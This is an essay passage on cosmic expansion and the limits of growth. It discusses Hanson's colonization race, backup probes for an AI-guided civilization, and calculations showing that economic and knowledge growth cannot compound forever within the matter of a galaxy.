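Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks what kind of colonist would win a race to settle the stars. He supposes that colonies are independent, that their values differ, and that an unclaimed star belongs to whoever arrives first. Eventually, the colonists at the frontier will be those who do whatever keeps them there. They will put their resources into *seeds*, small craft that can start new colonies, and into making the seeds tough. If one plain seed in a trillion would survive a journey, about one in a million would if it could penetrate twice as much, and one in a thousand if it could penetrate twice as much again. On average, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on. Colonists who fall behind and keep their ancestors' values will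 hurry to catch up, and few will stay to build a lasting civilization.

Ćirković thinks this prospect is almost a reductio ad absurdum of expansion, and that a civilization able to foresee it would choose another course. But foresight won't prevent it if each colony expects the others to race ahead anyway. Hanson (2008) writes that the mix of attitudes among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. They would do best to agree before anyone leaves. If a ship departs at 99 per cent of the speed of light and its builders change their minds a year later, a radio message will take 99 years to catch it.

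Neither Hanson nor Olson shows that the winners' way of life would be good. The objection to Land applies here too, since a forecast of who will win gives nobody a reason to admire them. It does give people with other values a practical reason to expand, at least far enough to prevent faster rivals from surrounding them. They may have to give up little to do so. If each stage is a million light years and ships travel at half the speed of light, a flight takes two million years. Colonists who stayed a thousand years longer at every stop would slow their frontier by only about 0.05 per cent. Haste would matter much more if the stops were stars a few light years apart.

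### A quiet middle course

Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, proposes a kind of expansion that Ćirković's two models leave out. The astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilizations guided by artificial intelligence would lose interest in galactic expansion if prestige was their main motive for it. Ivliev agrees about prestige, but thinks such a civilization would still want backups. It could send out small probes that carry scientific archives, genomes and instructions for making things, repair themselves, and make a limited number of copies of themselves. About 10,000 stars lie within 100 light years, so at one launch a year it could send a probe to each of them in 10,000 years.

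In his formula, a civilization should send backups if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy it at home, *V* is the value of its survival and *c* is the cost of the programme. Since *c* is tiny, almost any risk of such a disaster would justify sending them. The formula leaves out the chance that a backup fails and the chance that it causes harm. If a backup works with probability *s* and adds a risk *r* of destroying everything, the condition becomes (*ps* − *r*)*V* > *c*. If *r* is greater than *ps*, the civilization should not send backups, however little they cost.

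Émile Torres, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, argued in Nautilus that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. In Torres's view, settlers would diverge from one another, and no government could keep the peace between them. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this picture largely flawed, and warns that taking such scepticism too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Torres's argument is weaker against Ivliev's probes than against an empire, because a sealed archive on an asteroid is much less likely to be an enemy than a colony with an army.

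Expansion to create backups also has a natural end. If ten equally good sites each had an independent 10 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of losing them all would be one in ten billion, and an eleventh would add almost no further protection. Someone who wants a low risk of catastrophe can therefore support some expansion without wanting it to continue forever.

### How long growth could last

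An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year would reach 10^70 times its original size in about 8,100 years (ln(10^70)/ln(1.02) is about 8,139). Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, points out that the galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so the limit on output per atom that MacAskill describes would apply by then. Karnofsky's count is high because it treats all the galaxy's mass, including its dark matter, as hydrogen. Counting only the stars and gas would make the date only about 230 years earlier.

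Settling more of space doesn't solve the problem. If the frontier moves outwards at a constant speed *v*, the civilization fills a volume *V* = (4/3)π*v*³*t*³ after *t* years. The volume grows by 4π*v*³*t*² a year, so its proportional growth rate is 3/*t*, whatever the value of *v*.

| Years since expansion began | Yearly growth in volume | Time until volume doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 years |
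| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 260,000 years |

Growth drops below 2 per cent after 150 years. It falls even faster in a galaxy like ours, whose stars mostly lie in a disc. Once settlers reach the disc's upper and lower edges, they can only spread sideways, and the rate becomes 2/*t*. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) conclude in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* that long-run economic growth must be at most polynomial, so it cannot keep compounding at a fixed rate.

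Schliesser replied to MacAskill that people might keep getting more value from each atom. If value per unit of volume grows at a rate *q*, total growth is about *q* + 3/*t*, so permanent growth of 2 per cent requires *q* to stay near 2 per cent forever. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, tests this by imagining every atom in the galaxy as a person enjoying a perfect year, with each second worth as much as the world now produces in a year. Growth of 2 per cent would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counted ten times too many seconds in a year.) He concedes that more growth is possible in theory, but thinks that people who learned to arrange matter that well would approach the limit quickly rather than grow at a steady 2 per cent for thousands of years.

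Sandberg and Manheim make the even more generous assumption that all the galaxy's mass is turned into 4 × 10^40 people who each produce 10^100 dollars' worth of goods a year. Over 100,000 years, this would still be an average return of only about 0.3 per cent a year on everything humanity could invest today.

A civilization therefore cannot grow at a fixed percentage forever. If the atoms of one galaxy set the limit, a civilization that lasted a million years could grow at 2 per cent a year for less than 1 per cent of its history. The Center on Long-Term Risk emphasises that absolute growth follows a different pattern. The volume a spreading civilization adds each year rises with the square of time, so it adds a hundred times as much in year 10,000 as in year 1,000. Someone who values the amount added would see growth improve as long as the civilization kept spreading through new matter.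 But the accelerating expansion of the universe leaves only a finite amount of matter within reach, so this kind of growth must end too.

### Whether knowledge or refinement escapes the limit

Knowledge needs much less matter than an economy does, but storing it still takes some. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the matter of a supercluster could hold about 10^69 bits in practice. If people store 10^24 bits today and the total grows by 2 per cent a year, it will reach that limit in about 5,200 years. Understanding can improve without more storage, as when one law replaces a long table of measurements. Even so, a finite memory has a finite number of possible contents, so a civilization that went on learning forever would eventually have to forget something. It might run out of fundamental discoveries long before then.

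The empire-state's expansion ends when it runs out of matter to take, and the city-state's aim, efficiency, also has a limit. If a power source converts 1 per cent of its fuel's mass into energy, engineers can improve it at most a hundredfold, because by then it would convert all the mass and waste none.

People could still get better at what they do without the civilization as a whole growing or advancing, since each generation has to learn the violin from the beginning. This kind of growth could continue in a civilization of constant scale for as long as it had energy to live on, although its music might be no better in its last century than in its first.
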